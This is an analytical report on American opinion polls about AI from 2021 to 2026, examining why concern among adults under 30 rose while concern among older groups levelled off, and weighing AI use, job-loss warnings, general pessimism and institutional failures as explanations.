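Using AI seems to make people slightly more comfortable with it, at least in the short run, so heavy use is unlikely to be a direct cause of young adults' growing concern. But many of their worries are about the effects of relying on AI, especially that people will learn less and think less for themselves.

### Heavy users who expect harm

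In February 2026, two-thirds of adults under 30 used chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and they had heard more about them than any other age group:

| Age group | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Have heard a lot about them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 52% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 35% |
| 65 and older | 23% | 7% | 20% |

In the same survey, young adults were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. That is surprising, because people who use AI a lot are usually less worried about it. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked adults of all ages how often they interacted with AI, and compared this with their answers to the trend question:

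| Interacts with AI | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several times a day or more | 42% | 41% | 16% |
| Less than that, but at least several times a week | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Less often | 62% | 34% | 4% |

At that point, young adults' concern was about what their use of AI would predict. Only 26% of them interacted with AI less than several times a week, compared with 54% of people 65 and older. If concern depended only on how often people interacted with AI, each age group's figure would be the average of 42%, 45% and 62%, weighted by how many of its members were in each row:

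| Age group | Predicted concern, June 2025 | Actual concern, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 48% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 50% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 51% | 52% |
| 65 and older | 54% | 56% |

A year later, 55% of young adults were more concerned than excited. If the averages for each level of use had stayed the same, about 62% of young adults would have to interact with AI less than several times a week to produce that figure, more than twice the share in 2025. There is no sign that they cut back that much, so the rise must have come mostly from growing concern among people who used AI about as much as before.

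### How use and concern can rise together

A group can use AI more and become more concerned even if its frequent users are always the least concerned. In this invented example, concern rises by 15 points among frequent users and by the same amount among everyone else:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who use AI often | 40% | 60% |
| Concern among frequent users | 30% | 45% |
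| Concern among everyone else | 50% | 65% |
| Concern in the whole group | 42% | 53% |

In both years, the share who are concerned is 20 points lower among frequent AI users than among other young adults. Concern rose in both groups, and the growth in use offset only a little of that rise. Without that growth, the overall share would have reached 57%.

Nationally, the share of adults who interacted with AI several times a day or more grew from 27% in December 2022 to 31% in June 2025, while the share who did so less than several times a week fell from 44% to 38%. If the differences in concern between these groups had stayed the same, this shift alone would have lowered national concern by about 1 point, but concern rose by 12 points.

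People aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as young adults do, and their use has grown faster since 2024. If using chatbots made people worried, concern should have risen at least as much in the older group, but it rose by only 4 points, compared with 16 among young adults.

### Why frequent users may be less concerned

The 20-point difference in concern between frequent and infrequent users doesn't show how starting to use AI affects a person's concern. People who already like AI probably use it more, and people who distrust it may avoid it, so the difference could exist even if using AI changed no one's opinion.

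Other characteristics may affect both use and concern. In June 2025, 46% of people with a postgraduate degree interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of those with no more than a high school diploma. The postgraduates were also 11 points less concerned. Women used AI somewhat less than men and were 10 points more concerned. Pew also relied on people's own estimates of how often they interacted with AI, and many people don't notice it in products such as spam filters.

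Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025) reported a survey in which young people who used AI were more optimistic about their job prospects. But the survey did not test whether using AI had changed their views, and 55% of young people saw AI as a threat to their careers whether they used it or not.

Someone can also use AI without liking it. The Walton Family Foundation reports that in Gallup's survey of people aged 14 to 29, 41% of school students believed most or all of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they weren't supposed to. Students who believe this may feel that avoiding AI would put them at a disadvantage. About half of the students also expected to need AI in college. When Gallup asked young people to choose between AI and a human for services such as tutoring or financial advice, fewer than 20% chose AI.

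### Daily users have lost enthusiasm too

Feelings about AI differ enormously between young people who use it every day and those who never do. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) gives these figures:

| AI makes them feel | Daily users | People who never use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
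| Angry | 18% | 59% |

Yet the share of daily users who felt excited also fell by 18 points in a year, from 62% to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points. Falling use can't explain this, because about half of young people used AI at least weekly in both years.

Some of the change could have come from new daily users. Suppose a quarter of the daily users in 2026 were new, used AI only because their school or employer expected it, and were not excited about it. The excited share would then have fallen from 62% to about 47% without anyone losing enthusiasm. That is an extreme case, so at least some people who used AI every day probably became less excited.

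Daily users did not become noticeably more anxious or angry. Since they are only about a fifth of young people, the 9-point rise in anger among all young people must have come mainly from those who use AI less. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) states in its concluding section that negative feelings are rising even among frequent users, but the results for daily users don't support that.

Daily users may have been disappointed with AI. Among all young people, the share who agreed that AI could help them get work done faster fell by 10 points in a year, to 56%, and the share who thought it could help them learn faster fell by 7 points, to 46%. Someone who found AI less useful than they expected could lose their excitement, and so change their answer to Pew's question, without developing any new fear.

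Kennedy and colleagues found that the share of under-30s who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2022 to 62% in 2025. Among people 65 and older, the share rose by 13 points, to 32%.

Hearing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people more worried, though. Among all adults, the share who had heard a lot grew by 7 points in each of those three years, but concern jumped by 14 points in the first year and then hardly changed. The effect probably depends on what people hear, which Pew's question doesn't cover.

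### What happens when people try AI

Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from people's reasons for using it, because researchers assign its use at random. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. They encouraged about half the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

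Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them, or that AI products did more good than harm. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

Effects of this size would account for less than half of the 20-point difference in concern that Pew found between frequent and infrequent users, and the rest would reflect who chooses to use AI. This comparison is rough because the countries and questions were different, and months of use could have a larger effect than one session.

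All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them, so the study probably missed people who wanted nothing to do with AI. The researchers also asked for opinions immediately after the tasks, when a good experience was fresh. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that few workplaces had adopted these tools by mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as employers use them more.

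Trying a chatbot may also change people's feelings about that chatbot without changing their view of AI in general. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many still had little or no experience with chatbots. A short conversation made participants less afraid of the chatbot and of some familiar uses of AI, such as in medicine. It did not change their hopes for what AI could do for society.

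Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an algorithm assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that working under the algorithm had little effect on whether people supported using AI in government decisions, while factual information about AI changed their views considerably. The workers did not use AI themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but it suggests that people don't automatically apply their own experience of AI to questions about society.

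### Following people over time

A single session can't show how someone feels after a year of using AI for essays, job applications or advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot. As the sessions went on, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. But these are opinions of a tool, and someone who finds a chatbot more useful could also become more worried that it will replace them.

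*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change in attitudes because it followed the same 114 people for more than a year. Their self-assessed dependence on AI rose, while both their positive and negative attitudes weakened. Their average positive-attitude score was 3.84 at the start, 3.90 at the second survey and 3.65 at the third. Like Gallup's daily users, they kept using AI but became less enthusiastic, though not more hostile. However, the sample is small, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether using AI changed their attitudes or whether everyone's attitudes were changing.

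Using AI can also ease people's concern even as the public overall grows more cautious. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* describes a survey about AI in health care that people took twice. Among those who were unsure at first, people who had used or tried ChatGPT were more likely to decide that the benefits outweighed the risks. Overall, attitudes still became slightly more cautious. Older people were less likely to move from uncertainty to a positive view, so the study gives no reason to think that using ChatGPT makes young people in particular more worried.

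None of these studies focused on young Americans between 2024 and 2026, but one dataset covers part of that period. For the *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, researchers at Germany's Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025 about their use of generative AI and their attitudes to it. Analysis was still in progress in January 2026. If the sample includes enough young adults, the data could show whether those who started using AI more became more or less worried than others their age.

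### Fears about thinking and learning

Even if using AI makes people feel better about it in the short run, they may worry about its long-term effects. In June 2025, young adults were much more likely than people 65 and older to expect AI to weaken human abilities:

| View of AI's effect on people | Ages 18–29 | 65 and older |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will make people worse at thinking creatively | 61% | 42% |
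| It will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 58% | 40% |
| Highly concerned that using AI will leave people less able to manage without help | 57% | 46% |

The margin of error for these differences is about 5 points, so all three are larger than chance would explain. Older people were more likely to say they weren't sure about creativity and relationships, which accounts for some of the gap on those two questions.

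Young adults were less negative when Gottfried and colleagues asked about their own creativity in February 2026. A quarter thought chatbots helped it and 20% thought they hurt it, while the rest saw no effect or didn't use chatbots. Counting only people who use chatbots makes the age groups easier to compare:

| Age group | Chatbots help their creativity, among users | Chatbots hurt their creativity, among users |
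| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 38% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 48% | 17% |
| 65 and older | 43% | 9% |

Young users were the most likely to think that chatbots were harming their creativity. They may worry more about skills they are still developing, while someone of 55 has decades of practice. Using AI for more creative work probably doesn't explain the difference, since 34% of under-30s and the same share of people aged 30 to 49 used chatbots to create or edit images or videos.

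That would also explain why so many of them worry about learning. In Gallup's survey, 83% of Gen Z adults thought AI was very or somewhat likely to make learning more difficult in the future, compared with 74% of school students (K-12 Dive, 2026). Gallup asked specifically about "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster", which may have made people think of shortcuts. They might have been less negative about AI designed to teach.

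Many young people think AI can both help and hinder their learning. Across the whole survey, 80% thought AI would make learning harder and 46% agreed that it could help them learn faster, so at least 26% must have believed both. These views are compatible, because a student can use a chatbot to understand a chapter quickly and still suspect that always doing so will leave them less able to work through a difficult book alone.

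Young people were also more likely to expect AI to harm their ability to think carefully about information (42%) than to help it (25%). For coming up with their own ideas, 38% expected AI to harm their ability and 31% expected it to help. They were evenly divided on whether AI would help them find accurate information.

### Fears about work and relationships

Relying on AI at work can create a problem even for people who keep their jobs, because a beginner who hands routine tasks to a chatbot may finish sooner but miss the practice they need to become good at the job. In Pew's February survey, 41% of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for work tasks. The surveys don't directly measure whether these workers are missing practice, but Gallup found that 69% of young workers had more trust in work done without AI, while 28% had more trust in work done with its help. Those figures were similar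 a year earlier, so distrust of AI's work does not appear to have grown.

Among under-30s, 20% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of people aged 30 to 49 and 4% of those aged 50 to 64. Only 7% used them for companionship. Far more young adults believe AI will damage relationships, so most who believe this can't be basing it on their own experience of confiding in a chatbot. They may have seen friends confide in one, or be thinking of what could happen if more people do.

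Pew also asked people how chatbots affected their own relationships, and the answers did not differ much by age. Young adults differ more from older adults in what they expect AI to do to people in general.

### Are these fears as important as job loss?

In 2024, 61% of young adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in 2025 the same share expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively. People can expect something without worrying about it, so these percentages don't show which prospect worries young adults more.

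Kennedy and colleagues asked people to explain their views in their own words. Among the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks for society as high, the most common explanation, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Inaccurate information was mentioned by 18%, and a loss of control over AI by 17%. Job loss had been the most common reason for concern in 2021, but it must have come up less often here than the erosion of abilities.

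The two results aren't directly comparable, because Pew asked about concern in 2021 and about risks to society in 2025. Someone who worries mainly about their own career might not consider that a risk to society. The explanations also come from adults of all ages. Still, the results are good evidence that job loss is not the only major worry, and young adults are especially likely to think AI will weaken people's abilities.

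It is harder to show that these fears caused the recent rise in concern. Pew's figures on creativity and relationships come from a single survey in June 2025, and its question about people's own creativity comes from another in February 2026. If 61% of young adults already expected AI to damage creativity in 2024, that belief could explain why many were uneasy but not why more became concerned afterward.

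In Gallup's surveys, the share of young people who expected AI to help their creativity fell by 11 points from 2025 to 2026, and the share who expected it to help them find information fell by 6. Concern about critical thinking did not change significantly, although the concern about AI that Pew tracks rose by 8 points among young adults over roughly the same period. Young people seem to have become less hopeful that AI would improve their abilities, but there is less evidence that they became more afraid it would damage those abilities.

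The evidence for a growing fear of job loss is stronger than for growing fears about creativity and relationships. McClain and Park found that the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs rose between 2024 and 2026, on the same panel that recorded their rising concern. Pew would have to repeat its 2025 questions about creativity and relationships to find out whether those fears have grown too. They would be a more plausible cause of the rising concern if pessimism had grown much more among young adults than among people in their thirties and forties.

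## Do warnings, news coverage or wider pessimism explain the rise?

Young adults could have become more concerned about AI even if it had not affected them directly. Warnings of mass job loss may have frightened them, their pessimism about other things may have extended to AI, or they may resent how schools, employers and the government have handled AI. Of these explanations, warnings fit the evidence best, although nobody has measured their effect. Young Americans are very pessimistic in general, but they were about as pessimistic in early 2024, before the latest rise in their concern about AI.

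Each explanation predicts when concern should have risen, and among whom:

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected age pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of job loss and news about them | Concern rises once the forecasts are widely known | A rise at most ages, but larger among people starting a career |
| General pessimism | Young adults become gloomier about other things as their concern about AI rises | Older people's mood worsens less |
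| Failures by schools, employers and government | Concern rises as these failures start to affect people | A rise mainly among students and recent graduates |

### Forecasts of mass job loss

The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Axios published an interview with him on May 28, 2025, under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". According to Axios's summary, he warned that "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

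Amodei has since changed his emphasis several times, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). In January 2026 he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was more hopeful, suggesting that if AI did 90% of a job, people would focus on the other 10% and get far more done. In June he warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

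Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true.

Pew's June 2025 survey began 12 days after the interview and found young adults' concern 8 points higher than in August 2024. One interview is unlikely to explain much of that increase, especially since Amodei thought most people were "unaware that this is about to happen." His warnings could better explain the next 8-point increase, because it came during a year in which he repeated them in essays and interviews.

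Other executives had made similar predictions before Pew's 2025 survey. That January, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that his company would probably soon have an AI that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. In May, a LinkedIn executive wrote that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". The timing of the rise therefore fits executives' warnings as a whole better than Amodei's alone, although a few examples can't show that such warnings had become more common.

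### Why would the same headlines affect the young more?

In its report on Pew's 2026 results, Axios concluded that "alarming headlines and predictions of an impending job-loss bloodbath" were clearly affecting the mood. Axios, which had helped to create those headlines, may be right, but the polls it cited don't show where young people got their views.

News that reaches everyone might raise concern at every age, as happened in 2023. But between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among young adults and fell by 9 among people aged 50 to 64. Warnings can explain this only if they affected young people much more than older people.

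The warnings might help explain the rise because they were about young people. In the article that carried Amodei's forecast, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, told Axios that entry-level office and tech jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated". Older workers could read that as a threat to others rather than to themselves. But many people in their fifties have children looking for a first job, and worry about a household member losing work to AI was about equally common at every age in 2026.

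Young people may also hear shortened versions of the warnings. A clip of a chief executive predicting mass unemployment can easily leave out the time frame and the doubts. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), 34% of adults under 30 named social media, podcasts or YouTube as their main source of news, far more than chose any other source. But the survey had no questions about what young people had seen about AI, and it did not include older adults.

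Changes in how people expect AI to affect jobs partly support this explanation. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among young adults, but it also rose by 8 points among people aged 30 to 49. Perhaps warnings persuaded both groups that jobs would disappear, but only the younger group felt their own future was at stake.

Experts' forecasts had a small effect in Menon and Zhang's experiment, which is evidence against this explanation. However, hearing such warnings for a year could affect someone about to graduate more than reading one text affected the participants.

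Warnings could also harm young people who never hear them, if they lead employers to hire less. Axios argued that when AI executives predict the end of entry-level work, they give other employers "permission to pause hiring". These predictions can't have started the slowdown in junior hiring, which began at least two years before Amodei's interview, but they could have prolonged it.

A survey could test whether warnings raise concern by asking people how concerned they are about AI and whether they have heard that it might eliminate entry-level jobs, then asking the same people again a year later. If concern rose just as much among those who had not heard the warnings, news coverage would be an unlikely cause.

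### Is concern about AI part of a wider gloom?

The Harvard Youth Poll has surveyed young Americans since 2000 and now interviews about 2,000 people aged 18 to 29 twice a year. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that 69% were more fearful than hopeful about America's future in the latest edition, conducted from September 30 to October 7, 2026. For the first time, the share who expected to be financially worse off than their parents (27%) was larger than the share who expected to be better off (25%), although the difference was within the margin of error.

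Young Americans also have little faith in institutions. *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction* (Selker, 2026) reports that 15% trusted the federal government to do the right thing all or most of the time in the spring 2026 poll, the lowest share in more than 25 years of polling. Half agreed that people like them have no say in what the government does.

AI is one of many things young Americans worry about. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% of young people considered AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security. More said the same of the power of large corporations (68%) and the cost of living (79%). In the poll's spring edition, too few respondents named AI as their top national concern for it to get its own category.

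The Generation Lab poll of people aged 18 to 34 found a similar mood that summer. Generation Lab's Cyrus Beschloss described the group as "kind of thumbs-down on everything". Axios reported that nearly half rated the economy "poor", two-thirds disapproved of President Trump, and 36% trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living.

For this gloom to explain the rise in concern about AI, it must have grown at about the same time. The Harvard poll regularly asks whether the country is headed in the right direction or is on the wrong track. Here are some of its results for people aged 18 to 29, next to Pew's figures for concern about AI:

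| Harvard poll | Right direction | Wrong track | Concern about AI in a nearby Pew survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | 26% | 35% | 31% (November 2021) |
| March 2024 | 9% | 58% | 39% (August 2024) |
| November 2025 | 13% | 57% | 47% (June 2025) |
| March–April 2026 | 13% | 59% | 55% (June 2026) |
| September–October 2026 | 9% | 62% | no later survey |

Peck and Talev describe the latest 9% as the lowest in the poll's history, but the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2024) gives the same figure for March 2024. In *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026), the poll's director, John Della Volpe, also mentions the earlier result and says the new one did not surprise him.

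Between March 2024 and spring 2026, the share who thought the country was on the wrong track rose by 1 point, with a margin of error of about 4. Young adults' concern about AI rose by 16 points over roughly the same period. Even if everyone who accounted for that 1-point rise also became concerned about AI, they would explain only about 1 of the 16 points.

General pessimism could explain more of the change since 2021. The share of young people who said the country was on the wrong track rose by 24 points between March 2021 and spring 2026, the same as the rise in concern about AI between November 2021 and June 2026. If holding that view made a person 30 points more likely to be concerned about AI, its spread would account for about 7 points of the rise in concern. That estimate is probably too high, because young people were most positive about the country's direction in March 2021, and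 their mood may have soured before Pew's first survey that November.

The question about parents can be compared more closely with Pew's results, because Harvard asked it in the fall of 2021, around the time of Pew's first survey. The share who expected to be worse off than their parents rose 8 points, from 17% then to 25% in spring 2026, which is a third of the rise in concern about AI. The share who expected to be better off fell 11 points, from 39% to 28%, which is closer to the 14-point fall in excitement about AI. Changes on different questions are not strictly comparable, but young people's concern about AI seems to have grown faster than their pessimism about their finances.

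One weakness of the wrong-track question is that the answers depend on who is president. In November 2025, 33% of young Republicans but 4% of young Democrats thought the country was headed in the right direction, according to the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025). Young Democrats may have become much more pessimistic after President Trump took office while young Republicans became more optimistic, leaving the total almost unchanged.

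If that gloom explained the rise, concern about AI should have grown mainly among Democrats. Young people's worries about AI differ less by party than their views of the country do. In the same poll, 66% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. One poll can't show in which party concern grew, but Pew could find out by comparing young Democrats and Republicans across its surveys.

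The Harvard poll includes nobody over 29, so it can't show whether older people became gloomier too. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* found that 72% of voters aged 23 to 29 disapproved of the president in March 2026, as did 75% of those aged 30 to 34. If this kind of political discontent raised concern about AI, it should have done so among people in their early thirties as well. Pew found only a small rise in concern among people aged 30 to 49, although most of that group is older than 34.

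Pessimism may still have made young people more receptive to bad news about AI. Someone who already doubts they will live as well as their parents may find a forecast of mass unemployment easier to believe. That could help explain why warnings affected young adults more than others, but not why concern began to rise again after the summer of 2024.

### Did schools, employers and the government fail them?

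By contrast, an April 2026 article in the business magazine Fortune, *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational* (Lichtenberg, 2026), argues that young people's hostility to AI is a reasonable response to institutions that let them down. In Lichtenberg's account, colleges did not teach them to use AI, employers stopped hiring beginners, and the government offered no serious program to help workers adapt.

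The evidence about colleges is the most specific. In a Gallup survey, 42% of college students said their school discouraged AI use and 11% said their school banned it. In another survey, 63% of faculty thought their school's 2025 graduates were poorly prepared to use AI at work. Meanwhile, employers increasingly ask for AI skills.

Sami Wargo graduated from Marquette University in Milwaukee in 2026. Most of her classes banned AI, but many of the roughly 30 jobs she applied for required applicants to "collaborate with AI", a phrase she did not understand, according to CBS News' *Recent commencement speeches show students are souring on AI*.

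This contradiction would affect students and recent graduates more than older people, so it fits the age pattern in Pew's surveys. But in Harvard's spring 2026 survey, at most 31% of people under 30 were enrolled in college or in graduate or professional school. If concern had risen only among students, it would have had to rise by more than 50 points to raise the figure for the whole age group by 16 points.

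The explanation would be more plausible if it included recent graduates, but young people who didn't go to college are almost as pessimistic. In Harvard's fall 2025 poll, 45% of college students, 49% of college graduates and 42% of young people without a degree expected AI to take opportunities away from them. Young people also saw colleges as one of the country's few sources of strength, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they blame colleges for failing them.

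The figures on college rules come from one point in time, so they don't show whether students faced more restrictions in 2026 than in 2024. Entry-level hiring did weaken, but well before the latest rise in concern. The lack of government help affects workers of all ages, so it could explain the much faster rise in young people's concern only if it mattered more to them.

Daily AI users in Gallup's survey were far more excited and less angry about AI than people who never used it, although their excitement had fallen sharply. These results count against Lichtenberg's further claim that young people feel worse about AI the more they use it.

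### The commencement protests of May 2026

Graduates at several American colleges booed when speakers brought up AI at their commencement ceremonies. Interlochen Public Radio's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes four cases:

| College | What prompted the booing |
| --- | --- |
| University of Central Florida, May 8 | Real estate executive Gloria Caulfield called AI "the next industrial revolution" |
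| Middle Tennessee State University, May 9 | Record executive Scott Borchetta said that AI was changing music production, then told graduates to "deal with it" |
| University of Arizona, May 15 | Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that AI would shape the world |
| Glendale Community College, Arizona, mid-May | The president blamed a new AI system for reading out the wrong names |

At Marquette, the protest began months before the ceremony, after the university announced on February 23 that its speaker would be Chris Duffey, a graduate who leads AI work at Adobe. More than 200 accounts objected in comments on the Instagram announcement, according to the student news site Marquette Wire, and students petitioned for a different speaker. The university replied that Duffey's leadership in AI fitted its Catholic, Jesuit mission, and he gave the speech. Marquette University's *Highlights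 from Marquette’s 2026 Commencement ceremonies* (2026) quotes him telling graduates that they were entering the world "at a time of consequential change."

Some of the students objected because they feared for their careers, while others thought the choice of speaker betrayed Jesuit values or were tired of hearing about AI. Tyler Hegdahl, a business student, pointed out that professors told students not to use AI while the speaker had spent a decade promoting it. Marquette had no university-wide policy, so each professor set their own rules.

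Graduates elsewhere also mentioned AI's effects on the environment and on minority communities, and the money it makes for billionaires. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University, said students were excited when AI could write their essays but now didn't want it interfering with their job prospects. Her account matches the surveys' fall in excitement, though it is only one person's view.

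Graduates at very different colleges felt strongly enough about AI to interrupt their own ceremonies by booing, but the booing doesn't measure how many young adults agreed with them. If 250 people in a class of 5,000 boo, everyone hears them, even though they are only 5% of the class. People who like AI or don't care stay quiet. Reporters also had more reason to cover the ceremonies where graduates booed than the many where nobody did.

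Not all the booing was about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that some students in Arizona shouted about Schmidt's name appearing in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and noted that being named there does not imply wrongdoing. According to the Denver Gazette, a spokesperson said Schmidt had "nothing to do with" Epstein. Graduates at Glendale had just heard the wrong names read out, which would have annoyed them whatever the cause.

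The protests came too late to explain most of the rise. Young adults' concern had already reached 47% in June 2025, and Gallup found growing anger among Gen Z in early 2026. But the protests could have influenced Pew's latest result. Pew began interviewing on June 22, about five weeks after the Arizona ceremony, and seeing others their age boo may have made some young people with mixed feelings more likely to choose "more concerned."

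## Why did concern stop rising among people 30 and older?

Concern about AI jumped at every age in 2023, and most people over 30 may have had less reason than young adults to become more worried since then. That is the best available explanation for why their concern leveled off, but it doesn't explain why concern fell among people aged 50 to 64.

Between the summer of 2023 and June 2026, concern rose by 3 points among people aged 30 to 49, but fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64 and by 2 among those 65 and older. McClain and Park don't say why the earlier rise stopped. A good explanation would have to fit all three groups and the 13-point rise among young adults over the same period.

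### Do other surveys show a plateau?

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the share who answered "more harm than good" among all adults and among those under 30. About a fifth of adults are under 30, so we can estimate the figure for everyone else:

| AI does more harm than good | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
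| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18–29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| All adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| 30 and older (estimate) | 43% | 30% | 37% |

Here too, the views of young adults and older people moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2026. Older people's views improved a lot up to 2025, but then worsened by about 7 points in a year when Pew found almost no change in concern among people 30 and older.

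Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, also found that opinion had worsened. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Young adults can't have produced that 11-point rise alone. They are a fifth of adults, so the share of them who held this view would have had to rise by 55 points, from zero to its 2026 level of 55%.

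Pew's question may miss some increases in concern, since someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become much more worried without changing their answer.

The low concern among people aged 50 to 64 may also be specific to Pew's question, since people in their fifties didn't seem unusually relaxed about AI in two other polls. In the Quinnipiac poll, 79% of Generation X, then roughly 45 to 61 years old, were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with between 78% and 82% of Gen Z, millennials and baby boomers. Gallup found that the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 9 points in a year, to 84%.

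### The jump in 2023

One possible explanation for the plateau is that older people reacted to AI earlier, in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and young adults caught up later.

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. But greater awareness alone can't explain the jump in concern, because it rose among people at both levels of awareness:

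| Had heard about AI | Concern, December 2022 | Concern, summer 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lot | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 39% | 58% |

People who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than people who had heard a little. If concern had stayed the same within each group, moving 7% of adults from "a little" to "a lot" would have lowered national concern by about half a point. Either what people were hearing or how they reacted to it must have changed.

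Few people 65 and older could have been reacting to their own experience of ChatGPT. Only 4% of them had used it in 2023, compared with 33% of young adults, according to the *Appendix* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). Concern in this older group rose by 16 points, so at least 12 of those points came from people who had never tried it.

Commentators at the time mostly blamed news coverage. In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, the technology analyst Rob Enderle said articles about risks attract more readers than articles about benefits. Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said people mostly saw negative headlines. He also thought the meaning of "AI" had changed, since people surveyed in 2021 had "very different technologies" in mind.

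Both explanations fit the timing. Pew's December 2022 survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before most people had heard much about it. But neither man's view is based on a test, and Pew did not ask people why they had become more concerned.

Fear for their own jobs probably wasn't the main reason. In another Pew survey that summer, 63% of people who had heard of ChatGPT expected chatbots to have only a minor effect on their job, or none.

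Concern rose by similar amounts at every age in 2023, so older people did not react earlier than young adults. But only young adults had a second large rise, after the summer of 2024. The question is therefore why older people didn't react again.

### Could concern have reached a ceiling?

By the summer of 2023, concern was about 60% among people over 50. Perhaps almost everyone that age who was likely to become concerned already was.

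There is little evidence for a ceiling at 60%. In 2025, 62% of adults who interacted with AI less than several times a week were more concerned than excited, so concern in a large group can slightly exceed that level. A 60% ceiling also can't explain why concern among people aged 30 to 49 leveled off at around 50%. Each age group could have its own ceiling, but that would do little more than describe the plateau.

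Older people, too, can evidently still turn quickly against one aspect of AI without becoming more pessimistic about it overall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and most people took part both times. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 41% to 57% among people 65 and older, a larger increase than among young adults, who went from 58% to 70%. The share of the oldest group who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed, going from 32% to 30%.

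If concern had reached a ceiling, it would have stopped rising, but it would not have fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

A temporary scare would explain that fall better. Castro told TechNewsWorld that concerns about a technology typically fade as people become familiar with it. People who were alarmed by the news in 2023 may have calmed down when their own lives hardly changed. That would fit the improvement in Gallup's survey up to 2025. It would also fit the shift among people aged 50 to 64, since most of those who stopped being mainly concerned seem to have moved to mixed feelings rather than excitement. But it doesn't explain why the scare wore off so much less among people 65 and older.

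### Republicans and Democrats

Political party is another possible explanation, because older Americans are more likely to be Republicans and Republicans have become less concerned about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that concern among Republicans fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Among Democrats, it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it.

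Axios (2026) suggested that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. In the Harris poll it reported, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

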